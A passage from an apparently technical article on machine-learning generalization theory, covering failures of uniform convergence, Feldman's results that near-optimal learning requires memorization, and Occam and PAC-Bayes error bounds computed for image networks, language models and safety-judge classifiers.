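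Its actual description is much longer, because it also contains the stored inputs. Ten coordinates at ten bits each take 100 bits per example, so the bound is vacuous. A sample compression bound is also vacuous if rebuilding the hypothesis takes the whole sample. The smoother and the regression fit real-valued labels exactly, which takes infinitely many bits. In all these cases the description grows at least in proportion to the sample size, as a lookup table's does, while the risk stays low.

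### Bounds that must fail

Many bounds, including the Occam bound, rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error is close to risk for all hypotheses in some set at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that such bounds can be vacuous even when the set is as small as possible, containing only the hypotheses that the learner actually returns on typical samples.

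In their example, an input has a short part that carries the label and a long part of D coordinates that is noise. One step of gradient descent gives a linear classifier that has learned the label direction but has also added the noise of all m training inputs to its weights. A correct answer has a positive score, and the label part contributes +4 on any input. On a training input, that input's own noise contributes about +32. On a fresh input, the noise contributes a random amount around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 if m = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000. The classifier errs when that amount is below −4, which happens on about 3 fresh inputs in 100,000.

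Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole reversed sample wrong. That sample was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, so a bound that holds for most samples must cover many such pairs. It must then allow for a classifier with almost no risk and an error of 100% on a sample, a gap of nearly 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified every resulting point, even though its test error kept falling with more training data.

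Their theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the risk. They extend it to the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network without added noise. The theorem doesn't rule out success for learners trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, objected that the example only makes a good hypothesis look bad, whereas guaranteeing low risk requires showing that bad hypotheses rarely look good. This objection seems fair, and their own theorem avoids the problem. It covers any bound on the excess risk of smallest-norm regression that depends only on the fitted hypothesis, the sample size n and the allowed failure probability δ, as long as the bound holds for a broad class of distributions and doesn't worsen too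 quickly with more data. For some harmless-looking distributions, the excess risk falls at least as fast as a constant over √n, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant in at least half of samples.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, every input is new. In the second, all inputs come from a finite pool only a constant factor larger than the sample. Missing mass is then low, meaning that test inputs often repeat training inputs, and this raises the risk because an interpolating learner repeats the noise in their labels. Once the labels of repeated inputs are averaged, samples from the two situations look alike and lead to the same hypotheses. A valid bound computed from the hypothesis alone must be large in the second situation, so it is also large in the first, where the risk is low. The theorem doesn't apply to a held-out test, because the test's result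 also depends on other data.

Several replies recover part of the old approach. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replace the learned hypothesis with a surrogate, the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with noise-free labels. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogates, and a separate argument bounds how much the noise adds to the error. After Alexander Tsigler found a mistake in the paper, they restricted their regression result to the conditions Bartlett and colleagues had already given.

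*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) confirms that bounds based on the norm alone can't show any learning in its setting, but proves that a tighter version of uniform convergence works for low-norm predictors. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses this approach to derive conditions for benign overfitting. These arguments use the covariance of the inputs, so they don't contradict Bartlett and Long. They explain why a learner succeeds on a known distribution, but they don't certify an unfamiliar hypothesis from its own features.

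### The similarity measure does the work

A nearest-neighbour learner consists of the stored data, which are long, and a similarity measure, which can be very short. Its accuracy on new data depends heavily on the measure. In the running example, if the distance between two pairs is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, every stored pair is equally close to an unseen one. The learner then copies the answer of an arbitrary stored pair and is right about once in 113 times. Its risk is 73.4%, the same as the table's.

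If the distance is instead the difference between the two sums modulo 113, the risk is practically zero, but the addition is then part of computing the distance, as it was for the table that matched pairs by their ordinary sum. Cover and Hart's theorem gives no guarantee for the useless distance when inputs vary continuously because, as Devroye notes, their proof applies to separable spaces. In a separable space, some countable list of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and no such list exists under this distance.

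In smallest-norm regression, the scale of the coordinates plays the same role. In the case with 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, suppose we rescale the first coordinate to shrink its variance to that of the others. The data contain the same information, but the fit now recovers only about 1% of the first coefficient and misses nearly all of the signal.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, criticize the explanation that learners generalize because they pick the simplest model that fits, such as the one with the smallest norm. They argue that classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models to good prediction, but that no theorem does this for the low norm or short description of a single interpolating model. The Occam bound does depend on the length of a single description, but it guarantees little for a learner that fits noise.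 The rescaled regression also picks the smallest-norm fit, yet its predictions are useless. A small norm helps only when the chosen scales suit the task.

Success on unseen inputs is therefore evidence that the way a learner relates new inputs to old ones suits the task. This relation may be a short formula, but it doesn't have to be. For example, a table that assigns each of the 12,769 pairs to one of 113 groups also defines a perfect similarity measure, but it is as long as the complete table of sums.

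### Interpolation in neural networks

Large networks can fit random training labels, so they have the capacity to memorize their training data as well as learn a general rule. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training on real data produces a decision boundary that is simple at large scale but has many microscopic fluctuations around the training points, similar to the smoother's spikes. If so, part of a network that predicts well could be compact even though the whole network is not.

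Transformers can also memorize noisy examples in their input and still predict well. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) gave models labelled examples to classify from, with 40% of the labels flipped. In some configurations, the models reproduced the flipped labels and still answered every clean query correctly. When the two classes were too close together, the models failed at both.

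Benign overfitting is probably not the usual case. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all results showing it in networks require far more dimensions than data points. Experiments more often find tempered overfitting, in which noise raises the risk by a limited amount that more data don't remove. The nearest-neighbour rule behaves this way, with an error of 18% instead of 10%. *Deep lifts* (2026) proves risk bounds for interpolating networks when an adversary has corrupted some of the training labels. If a constant share of labels is corrupt, the bound no longer falls to zero with more data, because the networks use their extra width to memorize the corrupted examples.

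## Proofs that near-optimal learning must memorize

Interpolating learners can store noisy labels without much harm, but on the same problems other learners predict equally well without storing them. However, Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on some distributions a learner must memorize labels, including some wrong ones, to come close to the lowest achievable risk.

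### Memorizing a label

Feldman defines the memorization of training example i as a difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on all n examples) − P(correct on i after training on the other n − 1).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as a network's random starting weights. In the running example, a table scores 1 − 1/113 ≈ 0.99 on a pair that occurs once and 0 on a pair that occurs twice, because removing one copy leaves the other. A learner that always returns `(a+b)%113` scores 0 on every pair.

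The table's memorization score, averaged over all 3,830 examples, is 0.734, which equals the gap between its 100% training accuracy and its 26.6% accuracy on fresh pairs. Feldman proves that the score and the gap agree on average for every learner, provided that fresh accuracy is measured after training on one fewer example. So a network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average memorization score of about 0.24.

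### The value of an example seen once

In Feldman's model, the data are a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. All members of a subpopulation have the same label. Each subpopulation's frequency is a random draw from a list, rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. The learner may have the list, but it has no information about which subpopulation got which frequency.

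Suppose that a subpopulation occurs exactly once among n examples, which makes its example a singleton. If its frequency is about 1/n, the label will matter for about one in n future inputs. If it is an outlier with a far lower frequency, the label is practically worthless. The sample looks the same in both cases, so the value of fitting a singleton is its average frequency given that it occurred once:

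τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E averages over the possible frequencies. The formula weights each frequency by the chance that it produces a singleton, which is nα(1 − α)^(n−1).

Feldman's theorem, for data without label noise, is

expected risk ≥ lowest achievable risk + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong.

In the proof, labels give no information about frequencies, so the expected risk given the sample is a sum over subpopulations of expected frequency times the probability of a wrong answer. The smallest term for a subpopulation in the sample is zero, because the sample shows its label. For the others, the best answer is the most probable label. Every singleton that the learner gets wrong raises the expected risk by τ₁ above the minimum risk, and errors on examples that occur twice or more add similar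 terms.

Feldman works out the case of Zipf's law with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of fresh inputs also come from subpopulations that the sample missed. With ten equally likely labels, guesses on those inputs are wrong 90% of the time, so the lowest achievable risk is about 15%. A learner that also guesses on the singletons adds 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 7 percentage points of risk. With two labels, the lowest risk is 8.5% and the added risk is 4 percentage points.

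These losses require subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n. If every frequency is much higher or much lower, the sample may still contain many singletons, but ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. Another of Feldman's examples shows why a learner can't pick out only the useful singletons. Half of the probability lies on n/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n, and the other half on n²/2 subpopulations of frequency 1/n². For n = 50,000, this gives about 34,200 singletons, but only about 9,200 come from the more frequent subpopulations. A learner that had the exact frequencies could ignore the other singletons and lose at most 1/n. Without the frequencies, a learner that gets half of its training examples wrong loses more than 13 points.

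The same argument applies to wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are replaced with random ones, a singleton's observed label is still the most probable one, and not fitting it raises the error by at least 0.9 × τ₁. A near-optimal learner therefore has to fit singletons' wrong labels too. In a subpopulation with many examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, so the learner has no reason to store the wrong ones.

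One of the theorem's two conditions is that the learner cannot predict an example's label from the rest of the data. Feldman's calculations meet this condition because labels are random across subpopulations. Modular addition does not meet it, because the nine-character rule would get every singleton right without having seen it, even if the pairs followed a long-tailed distribution. Feldman notes that a simple rule may exist but be too hard to compute from the sample, and then memorizing is still the best available strategy.

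Second, when no input ever repeats, changing a learner's answers on only its training inputs does not change its risk. Feldman therefore assumes that the learner's answer on an example carries over to the example's subpopulation. This holds for nearest-neighbour rules when the subpopulations are well separated, and Feldman proves it for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions. For neural networks it is only plausible, so it had to be tested experimentally.

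### Experiments on image networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorization in ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. Retraining without each example separately would have taken millions of runs. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes.

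On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The difference is fairly small, though random removal mostly takes out easy images that the network could do without. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 examples scored above 0.25. Highly memorized images were a mix of unusual but correctly labelled pictures, ambiguous ones and labelling errors.

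In a more direct test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class. They counted a pair only if training on the first image raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points.

| Data | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9% of the test set) | 1,298 |
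| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 (0.3%) | 31 |

On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000, lowered accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 affected test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. So memorizing these training images helped almost entirely on a few similar test images, as the theory predicts.

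Some of this benefit may come from a flaw in the test set, because CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. Influences above 40 points nearly always involved such pairs, and in these cases the network resembles a lookup table that already contains the test image. But more than 80% of the influences were below 40 points, and most of those involved similar pictures from different series.

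Later work has mostly refined these measurements. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) review definitions and methods in *SoK*. They recommend estimates based on retraining when there is enough computing power, because the common shortcut that uses derivatives of the loss often agrees poorly with the result of leaving an example out. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe substitutes that need less computing power and are calculated during a single training run. They also object that current frameworks lump together rare classes, unusual members of common classes and plain errors. The criticism is fair for anyone who wants to stop a network from storing errors, but Feldman argues that it may be impossible to tell from the sample which of the three a singleton is.

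Other researchers have suppressed memorization and measured the drop in accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change the trained model. In results that Feldman cites, it lowered the accuracy of the same networks from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The noise added for privacy might explain part of the drop. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead penalized memorization on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 images, and results for larger classes were mixed. Feldman's theorem assumes that the training and test data follow the same distribution, but this test set did not share the training set's imbalance, so rare classes counted for more than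 they would under the theorem.

### Storing details that don't matter

A label takes only a few bits to store, but a learner may also have to store the input. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved this for one task in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020). The inputs are strings of d bits drawn from clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions and leaves the rest random, and the learner must name the cluster an input came from.

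For example, suppose there are 1,000 clusters, d is 10,000, and each cluster fixes about 350 positions. Two members of a cluster agree on about 5,175 positions, while unrelated inputs agree on about 5,000, with a chance variation of about 50. With one training example per cluster, a learner can use this excess of 175 to recognize new members, but it cannot tell which positions produce the excess. If it stores only half of the positions, the excess falls to about 87 while the chance variation falls only to about 35, so recognition becomes less reliable. The learner therefore has to keep most of the example, including the roughly 9,650 random positions unrelated to the cluster.

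Brown and colleagues measure this with conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the model reveals about the training data to someone who already has the exact distribution. They prove that for suitable tasks, every learner whose risk is within a small constant of the lowest achievable produces a model that reveals at least a constant times nd bits, so the model stores a fixed fraction of its entire training data. Their proof for clusters can't give a constant above about 0.72 bits per stored bit, though they conjecture that the true value is 1. In separate experiments, they recovered an average of more than 97% of the bits of singletons just by querying trained classifiers.

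Much smaller models exist for the same task. Listing 17 fixed positions and their values takes about 240 bits per cluster, and an input from one cluster matches any of the other 999 lists less than 1% of the time. But a learner needs several examples per cluster to find the fixed positions, so one that succeeds on new data after training on a small sample cannot be using this compact model.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how this burden shrinks with more data. Its simplest task is to decide whether a point in d dimensions comes from a particular cluster or from the background. The proof uses the correlation between two members of the cluster. With d = 10,000 and a correlation of 1% in each coordinate, each bit that a model retains about a training example provides at most 0.01² = 1/10,000 of a bit about a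 new member. An error rate of one third or less requires at least a third of a bit about the new member, so the model must retain at least 3,333 bits about the example. At most 1% of those bits can be about the cluster's centre, which leaves about 3,300 that are specific to the example. This error rate is achievable, since simply comparing the new point with the stored example gives an error rate of about 31%.

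When a cluster has m examples, the required information falls roughly as d/m, and simple learners come close to this limit as long as m is at most about √d. On Brown and colleagues' task, the required information falls by a factor of about four with each additional example. A model trained on long-tailed data therefore has to store the most about the clusters it has seen least.

These proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also cites a result that gives reason not to claim too broadly that memorization is necessary.

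### What an exception costs in the Occam bound

The Occam bound penalizes the storage that these theorems require. Suppose a 200-bit rule gets 1,000 of 50,000 training examples wrong, and a learner could store those examples as exceptions. Each exception needs perhaps 30 bits, with 23 to identify one of about 8 million possible subpopulations and 7 to identify one of 100 labels. The list takes 30,000 bits, which alone would make the square-root term √(30,000 × ln 2 / 100,000) ≈ 0.46. The table below gives the full bounds for δ = 5%. Its last column uses the coin-divergence form kl from the PAC-Bayes bounds, with the Occam penalty in place of the KL divergence.

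| Hypothesis | Bits | Training error | Square-root bound | Tighter bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 200 | 2% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Rule with 1,000 exceptions | 30,200 | 0 | 45.8% | 34.2% |

Storing the exceptions probably lowers the true risk. If they are singletons from Feldman's Zipf distribution, it lowers the risk by 1,000 × 0.47/50,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, about a thousand well-chosen training images accounted for 2.5 points of accuracy. A learner that minimizes the bound would still leave the exceptions misclassified, as with the single mistyped label in the running example. This holds whatever the exact figures, as long as the square-root term stays below 1. Adding exceptions can then lower the bound only if each takes fewer than 4/ln 2 ≈ 5.8 bits, and naming one of 100 labels already takes 6.6.

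The two results don't contradict each other, because the Occam bound must hold for every distribution, including one in which all the singletons are outliers. Feldman makes this point about any bound that doesn't use the list of frequencies. Feldman's gain is an average over distributions, with the additional assumption that they have a long tail. A held-out test can confirm the gain, but the training sample can't, because each exception is learned from the only training example that could have tested it.

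On long-tailed data whose rare cases don't follow from the common ones, an accurate learner must combine a rule with a table. The table can be a large part of the learner. Storing the 18,099 memorized CIFAR-100 images at 30 bits each would take about 543,000 bits, which raises the square-root term to 1.94 and makes the bound vacuous.

The stored part need not be a separate list, however. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 examples scored above 0.25 for memorization, instead of 18,099, which suggests that the earlier layers had already placed memorized images close to others of their class. Stored details may also be useful beyond their own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of data, that a learner can fit every training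 example, recover many features it has rarely seen, and still predict well on new combinations of them.

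## Error bounds computed for trained networks

An accurate learner may have to store so many exceptions that its Occam bound becomes vacuous. How close a real network comes to that point depends on how short its description can be made. ResNet-50, the image network in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, has about 25.6 million weights, or 818 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. A plain list of the 1.28 million ImageNet labels takes about 12.8 million bits. The network's description must therefore shrink by a factor of about 64 before the bound can guarantee better accuracy than random guessing.

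### From weights to bits

The usual procedure begins by limiting what training can change. One way is to train in a random subspace, where

weights = w₀ + P·v.

Here w₀ holds the random starting weights and P is a large random matrix, both generated from a seed fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the short vector v, so someone with the seed and the program can rebuild the network from v alone.

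Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does something similar for an already trained network. It keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of rank 1 contain 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. TinyLoRA combines the main directions of the fixed matrix using fixed random matrices, which can leave only one number to train.

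The next step is quantization, which rounds each trained number to one of a few levels. A lossless code then gives common levels shorter codewords. The description length also includes the bits needed to record the values of the levels and every setting that the researcher picked after seeing the data. Recording which of ten settings was chosen takes four bits. The search adds no further bits, as in any Occam bound. The last step is to measure the quantized network's training error and put it into the Occam or PAC-Bayes formula along with the description length.

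### One case from bits to percentage

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this procedure to Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The mathematics task had 456,285 training problems.

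The teacher was trained first, using ordinary LoRA of rank 64, which has far too many numbers for a useful bound. A student with TinyLoRA was then trained to imitate the teacher token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The student has 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total, which quantization rounds to five levels. At a fixed three bits each they would take 11,952 bits, but a code that adapts to how often each level occurs needs only 7,642. The five levels take 16 bits each, and four more bits record which of ten possible numbers of levels was best. The total is C = 7,726 bits.

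The bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(ln(3/δ) / 2m₀) − (1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m).

Here m is the number of training problems. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on only m₀ = 4,096 of them, with k = 64 answers to each, and the first square root accounts for the resulting estimation error. The factor 1 + 1/√k accounts for the random sampling of the model's words. The proof treats that randomness as noise drawn independently of the hypothesis, so the union bound still applies. The term 2 ln C comes from making the code prefix-free.

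With δ = 5%, C ln 2 is 5,355, 2 ln C is 18 and ln 60 is 4.1, which sum to 5,377. Dividing by 912,570 and taking the square root gives 0.0768, and multiplying by 1.125 gives 0.0864. The shortcut adds 0.0224, for a total of 0.1088. At 95% confidence, the student's accuracy on new problems is at most 10.9 percentage points below its measured training accuracy.

The same calculation gives 7.7 points for programming, 8.3 for general knowledge and 6.0 for translating questions into database queries, where the description was slightly longer but there were 2.5 million training examples. In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the untrained base model. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds at every quantization level.

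### From handwritten digits to language models

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy popularized such calculations in 2017 with *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They used PAC-Bayes bounds with Gaussian noise on the weights, as John Langford and Rich Caruana had done for much smaller networks. They trained a network of about 471,000 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. After this ordinary training, they adjusted the weights and the noise to make the bound as small as possible.

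The noisy network's KL divergence from a prior centred on the random starting weights was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. Its training error was 2.8%, and its test error was 3.4%, below the bound of 16.1%. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 290,000 bits and the bound became vacuous.

Wenda Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). They removed most of the weights of MobileNet, a small image network, and quantized the rest. Describing the compressed network took 350 kibibytes, or 2.9 million bits, after a discount for the noise that the weights tolerate. The resulting upper bound on the error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for blind guessing and roughly 40% for the network itself.

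Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter error bounds in 2022 by training in random subspaces and adapting the quantization levels during training. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, their bound for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, was 58.2%, or 35.1% when they started from a network already trained on ImageNet. Ordinary networks of this kind misclassify fewer than 10% of new CIFAR-10 images, so even the better bound is several times their actual error.

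For language models, the usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token, which has no upper limit because a model can give the actual token almost no probability. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) caps the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. Lotfi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights using LoRA within a random subspace and obtained a bound of 12.1 bits per token. Uniform guessing among the 50,257 possible tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits, and a fully trained GPT-2 of this size has a loss of about 4.5.

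### Counting tokens instead of texts

The bound treats each stretch of text as one training example, because the tokens within a text depend on each other. The training data had about 9 billion tokens but only about 8.8 million examples of 1,024 tokens each. Later work counts every token separately, using Kazuoki Azuma's version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent sequences.

Fix a hypothesis and go through the training text from left to right. At each position, the loss on the actual next token differs from its expected value given the preceding tokens. These differences may depend on everything that came before, but each has an average of zero given its past. That is enough for Hoeffding's argument, which multiplies the exponential bounds one position at a time. If the losses lie in a range of width Δ and there are N tokens, then with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in the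 code satisfies

average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

Storing 124 million weights at four bits each takes 496 million bits. For the next-token error rate, Δ is 1. The penalty is then about 442 percentage points if each stretch of text counts as one example, and about 14 percentage points if each token does.

The expected loss in this formula is an average over the contexts in the training text, with each token redrawn given the actual words before it. This bound is tighter partly because it doesn't cover the contexts in a new document.

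*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Marc Finzi and colleagues, 2025) improves the per-token bound for models whose size suits their training budget, which see about 20 tokens per weight. At four bits per weight, describing such a model takes about 0.2 bits per training token. But with a loss range of about 19 bits, Azuma's inequality still gives a penalty of about 5 bits per token. The paper replaces most of the dependence on the range with a measure of how much the losses vary. The resulting bound on the gap between expected and training loss shrinks as models grow, because larger models have less variable losses and lose less from quantization, while the number of tokens per weight stays the same. A prequential code, which encodes each data point with a model trained on the points before it, tightens the bound further.

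### Describing only the change

For a network trained from random initialization, the bits describe the whole classifier, given a short program and a seed. For a fine-tuned language model, they describe only the change from the pretrained model, which can be extremely small.

A prompt, for example, changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech, using between 150 and 300 labelled comments. The prior is a language model's probability for the prompt. The search chose "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits when the prior model has first read a short note about the task. The bound on its error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, just below the 50% of a coin toss, and its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimized for accuracy alone,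 took 120 bits and had a vacuous bound of 163%, though its test error was 14.1%.

The note added no bits because its wording didn't depend on the examples. It reduced the bits needed for a handwritten prompt from 57 to 39.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives error bounds for models that classify the outputs of other models as safe or unsafe. Its most compact method trains as little as one number per layer. For Llama Guard 3, a judge with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, two bits per number and one shared 16-bit scale add up to 80 bits. With 792 labelled examples from the Egida benchmark, the error bound is 38.2% and the test error is 14.3%. On BeaverTails, which has 300,567 examples, a version with 128 four-bit numbers has a bound of 20.0% and a test error of 18.2%.

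Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, describe the training process instead of the weights. Their algorithm proposes modified versions of a model and learns only which version did better on the whole training set. If the random seed is fixed in advance, b comparisons with two possible outcomes can lead to at most 2^b final models, however many weights change. For a gap of at most ε between training and true loss, with s training examples, the number of comparisons must satisfy

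b ≤ (2sε² + ln δ) / ln 2 − 1.

With 7,500 examples and δ = 5%, the learner can make up to 211 comparisons to keep the gap within 10 points, but only 48 to keep it within 5. These limits come from the Occam bound, with the comparison results as the codeword.

### The price of compression

These bounds apply to the compressed network, which is usually less accurate than the original. Zhu and colleagues' student networks kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, but the teachers have no useful bound. On BeaverTails, Lamb and colleagues' ordinary LoRA judges had test errors of about 14%, compared with 16% to 21% for their most compact judges. The ordinary LoRA judges took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to encode, so their bounds were all vacuous.

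Lamb and colleagues emphasize that shorter adaptations consistently get tighter bounds. This follows largely from the formula, which includes the description length, so it is only weak evidence that shorter descriptions generalize better. In their experiments, the longest adaptations usually had the lowest test error. That fits Feldman's argument that some stored details are useful, although the compact adaptations may also be too restricted to fit the task.

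The pretrained model counts as zero bits, provided it doesn't depend on the training sample. Lamb and colleagues say they know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the judges' pretraining data. The condition is less plausible for Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems, which come from a collection published in 2024. The base model, Qwen3.5, appeared in February 2026, so it may well have been trained on many of them. In that case the prior depends on the sample and the proof no longer applies.

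The formula also assumes that the training examples are drawn independently. Collections of web pages and exam problems contain copies and close variants, so their effective size may be smaller than the count in the formula.

### Why a held-out test is usually tighter

If Zhu and colleagues had kept the 4,096 problems on which they measured accuracy out of the training set, Hoeffding's formula would have put the true accuracy at most 1.9 points below the measured one, instead of 10.9. The training set would have shrunk by less than 1%. Lamb and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out tests directly. On their two small benchmarks, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter when they held out very few examples, but the held-out test gave a tighter bound once they held out about 10% of the data. On a benchmark of 28,984 examples, holding out 1% was enough.

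One objection to held-out bounds is that they don't reflect the model's complexity and therefore can't explain why it generalizes. They do lack this information, but a bound that includes a complexity term doesn't automatically explain generalization either.

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) derive an error bound using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound's complexity term is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features from a dictionary of m, which is roughly P ln(em/P). For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 evaluation samples.

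But they fix the language model and the autoencoder before looking at the evaluation data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the model's loss. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound, and defend theirs as a source of structural insight. Since the guarantee would hold without counting features, its success isn't evidence that sparse features make the model generalize.

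### What a non-vacuous bound proves

When the description length does constrain the result, the bound has an exact interpretation. Suppose there are K equally common labels. Sending n of them as a plain list takes n log₂ K bits. A sender could instead describe a hypothesis in L bits and then correct its mistakes. If its training error is q, the corrections take about

n [q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)) + q log₂(K − 1)] bits.

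The tighter form of the bound, which uses the divergence between two coins, is better than blind guessing exactly when the hypothesis and its corrections together take fewer bits than the plain list of labels, apart from a small allowance for δ and the sample size. For a hypothesis that fits every example, the condition is L < n log₂ K.

A lookup table of the training labels can never meet this condition, because it contains the full list of labels. For Dziugaite and Roy's network, the hypothesis takes about 7,400 bits and the corrections about 10,100, compared with 55,000 for the plain list. The table below shows how much shorter other hypotheses are than their lists of training labels.

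| Data | What the bits describe | Bits | Training labels as a plain list | Bound | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, two groups of digits | Noisy network, from its random start | 7,400 | 55,000 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | Compressed MobileNet | 2.9 million | 12.8 million | 96.5% | about 40% |
| Hate speech | Prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 150–300 | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Egida | Change to Llama Guard 3 8B | 80 | 792 | 38.2% | 14.3% |
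| BeaverTails | Change to Llama Guard 3 8B | 528 | 300,567 | 20.0% | 18.2% |

For the mathematics problems, Zhu and colleagues' 7,726 bits come to one bit for every 59 training problems. The update is too small to store even a yes or no for each problem, so the student didn't learn a table of answers from the sample.

Such a bound rules out a full lookup table in the part of the model that the bits describe, but that part could still contain a small table. The MNIST network's 7,400 bits could list about 470 training images as exceptions if they encoded nothing else. For fine-tuned models, the bound doesn't show how the pretrained part works. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-4B has about 140,000 bits per mathematics problem, so it could store many solutions that the short update only makes easier to reach.

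A vacuous bound also doesn't prove that a model lacks a short description, because it may only mean that nobody has found one short enough. The LoRA judges show that a model with a vacuous bound can still predict better than related compact models.

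## Code lengths measured along the training run

A sender can describe a network by listing its final weights or by describing the training run that produced them. If the receiver has the same starting weights and training program, the message only needs to contain the information the run took from the data.

### Sixteen labels in two codes

In one example, the whole numbers from 1 to 11 are labeled "low" and those from 12 to 16 are labeled "high". A receiver who already has the numbers needs the labels, which take 16 bits to send as a plain list.

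A two-part code sends a model first and then the data, encoded using the model. Here the model can be a cut between low and high numbers. The cut has 17 possible positions, including one below 1 and one above 16, so naming it takes log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits. The cut determines the labels, so they need no further bits.

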